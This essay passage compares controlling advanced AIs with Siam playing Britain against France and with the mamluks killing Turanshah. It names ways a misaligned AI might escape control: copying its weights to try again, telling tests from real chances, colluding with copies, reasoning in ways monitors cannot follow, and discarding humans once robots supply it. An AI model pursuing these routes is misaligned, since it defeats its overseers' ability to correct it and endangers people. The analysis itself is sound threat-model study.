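To keep its independence, Siam ceded more land to France in 1904 and 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In exchange, France in 1907 returned two smaller districts and gave up its legal privileges for its Asian subjects in Siam, and in 1909 Britain recognised Siamese rule over Pattani in the south.

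Distance helped Siam, because Britain and France governed from Europe, had colonies elsewhere to defend, and would have had to send troops a long way to occupy the country. The mamluks were already in the camp of the heir, Turanshah. Britain and France also had reason to fear that a fight over Siam would turn into a much larger war, whereas the mamluks expected no comparable punishment for killing Turanshah.

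Siam could still offer Britain and France land, trade, and a government that could keep order more cheaply than a colonial army. If either power had pressed too hard, Siam could have moved closer to the other. King Chulalongkorn visited fourteen European nations in 1897 to strengthen relations and help secure the country's independence. The mamluks, by contrast, already commanded the army and could take most of what the heir had to offer.

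Playing Britain and France against each other did not save Burma. Its last king sought closer ties with France, which gave Britain another reason to invade in 1885, and France did not come to his aid. A rival protects a weaker party only if it cares enough about the outcome to fight, or if the other rival thinks it does.

Siam is also a better precedent for surviving among stronger powers than for controlling them, since it never gave orders to Britain or France. If people came through a contest between superintelligences as well as Siam did, they would keep a smaller territory and govern themselves within it. Supporters of divide and conquer hope for more, because they want the AIs to keep working for people.

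### How AIs differ from soldiers and empires

Soldiers think and act about as fast as the rulers they plot against. A sultan's minister who hears a rumour in the morning may be able to arrest a general by evening. AIs could plan and revise a plot many times in those hours, so human owners are in a worse position than a sultan unless they slow their AIs down.

The ability to copy an AI helps both the AI and its owner. Unlike an executed general, a misaligned model that has copied its weights elsewhere can try again. But the owner can also test the model in ways no sultan could test a commander, by making a thousand copies and staging a different false conspiracy for each to see what it does. If the model fails, the owner can go back to an earlier version. This advantage lasts only as long as the owner controls the weights and the AI cannot tell the tests from real opportunities.

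Copies of the same model may also have less to fear from each other than rival forces do. A palace guard resists an army coup partly because the army might disband it afterwards. If one copy seized power, the others might expect it to pursue exactly what they wanted, and so would have no reason to resist. This fear would therefore lead AIs to resist each other only if their aims differed.

Different aims might not stop AIs from colluding if they could inspect each other's minds. The rival forces in De Bruin's cases resisted because they could not trust the plotters' promises. If AIs could verify such promises or build a joint successor, they would remove the main reason that counterbalancing seems to work. Nobody has shown that AIs can do either. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's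 MRI scans.

For now, a company can probably monitor its AIs more closely than a sultan could monitor the people he relied on. It can record an AI's messages and much of the reasoning it writes down, whereas a sultan needed spies. But these records protect the company only if someone reads them in time, which OpenAI did not do in July 2026. They would also become less useful if AIs learned to reason in ways that people could not follow.

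For now, AIs also depend on people even more than soldiers do. Mamluks could seize grain from a village, but an AI without capable robots cannot mine copper, build a chip factory or replace a burnt-out transformer. An AI that got rid of its owners today would probably soon stop running. People therefore have something they can refuse to provide, as Siam did, though the AI might persuade or pay others to do the work.

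AIs' dependence on people would fade if robots took over supplying their power, chips and repairs. The mamluks needed peasants to grow their food and pay their taxes, so most Egyptians went on farming after the mamluks took power in 1250. AIs that could supply themselves would not have that reason to keep people alive.
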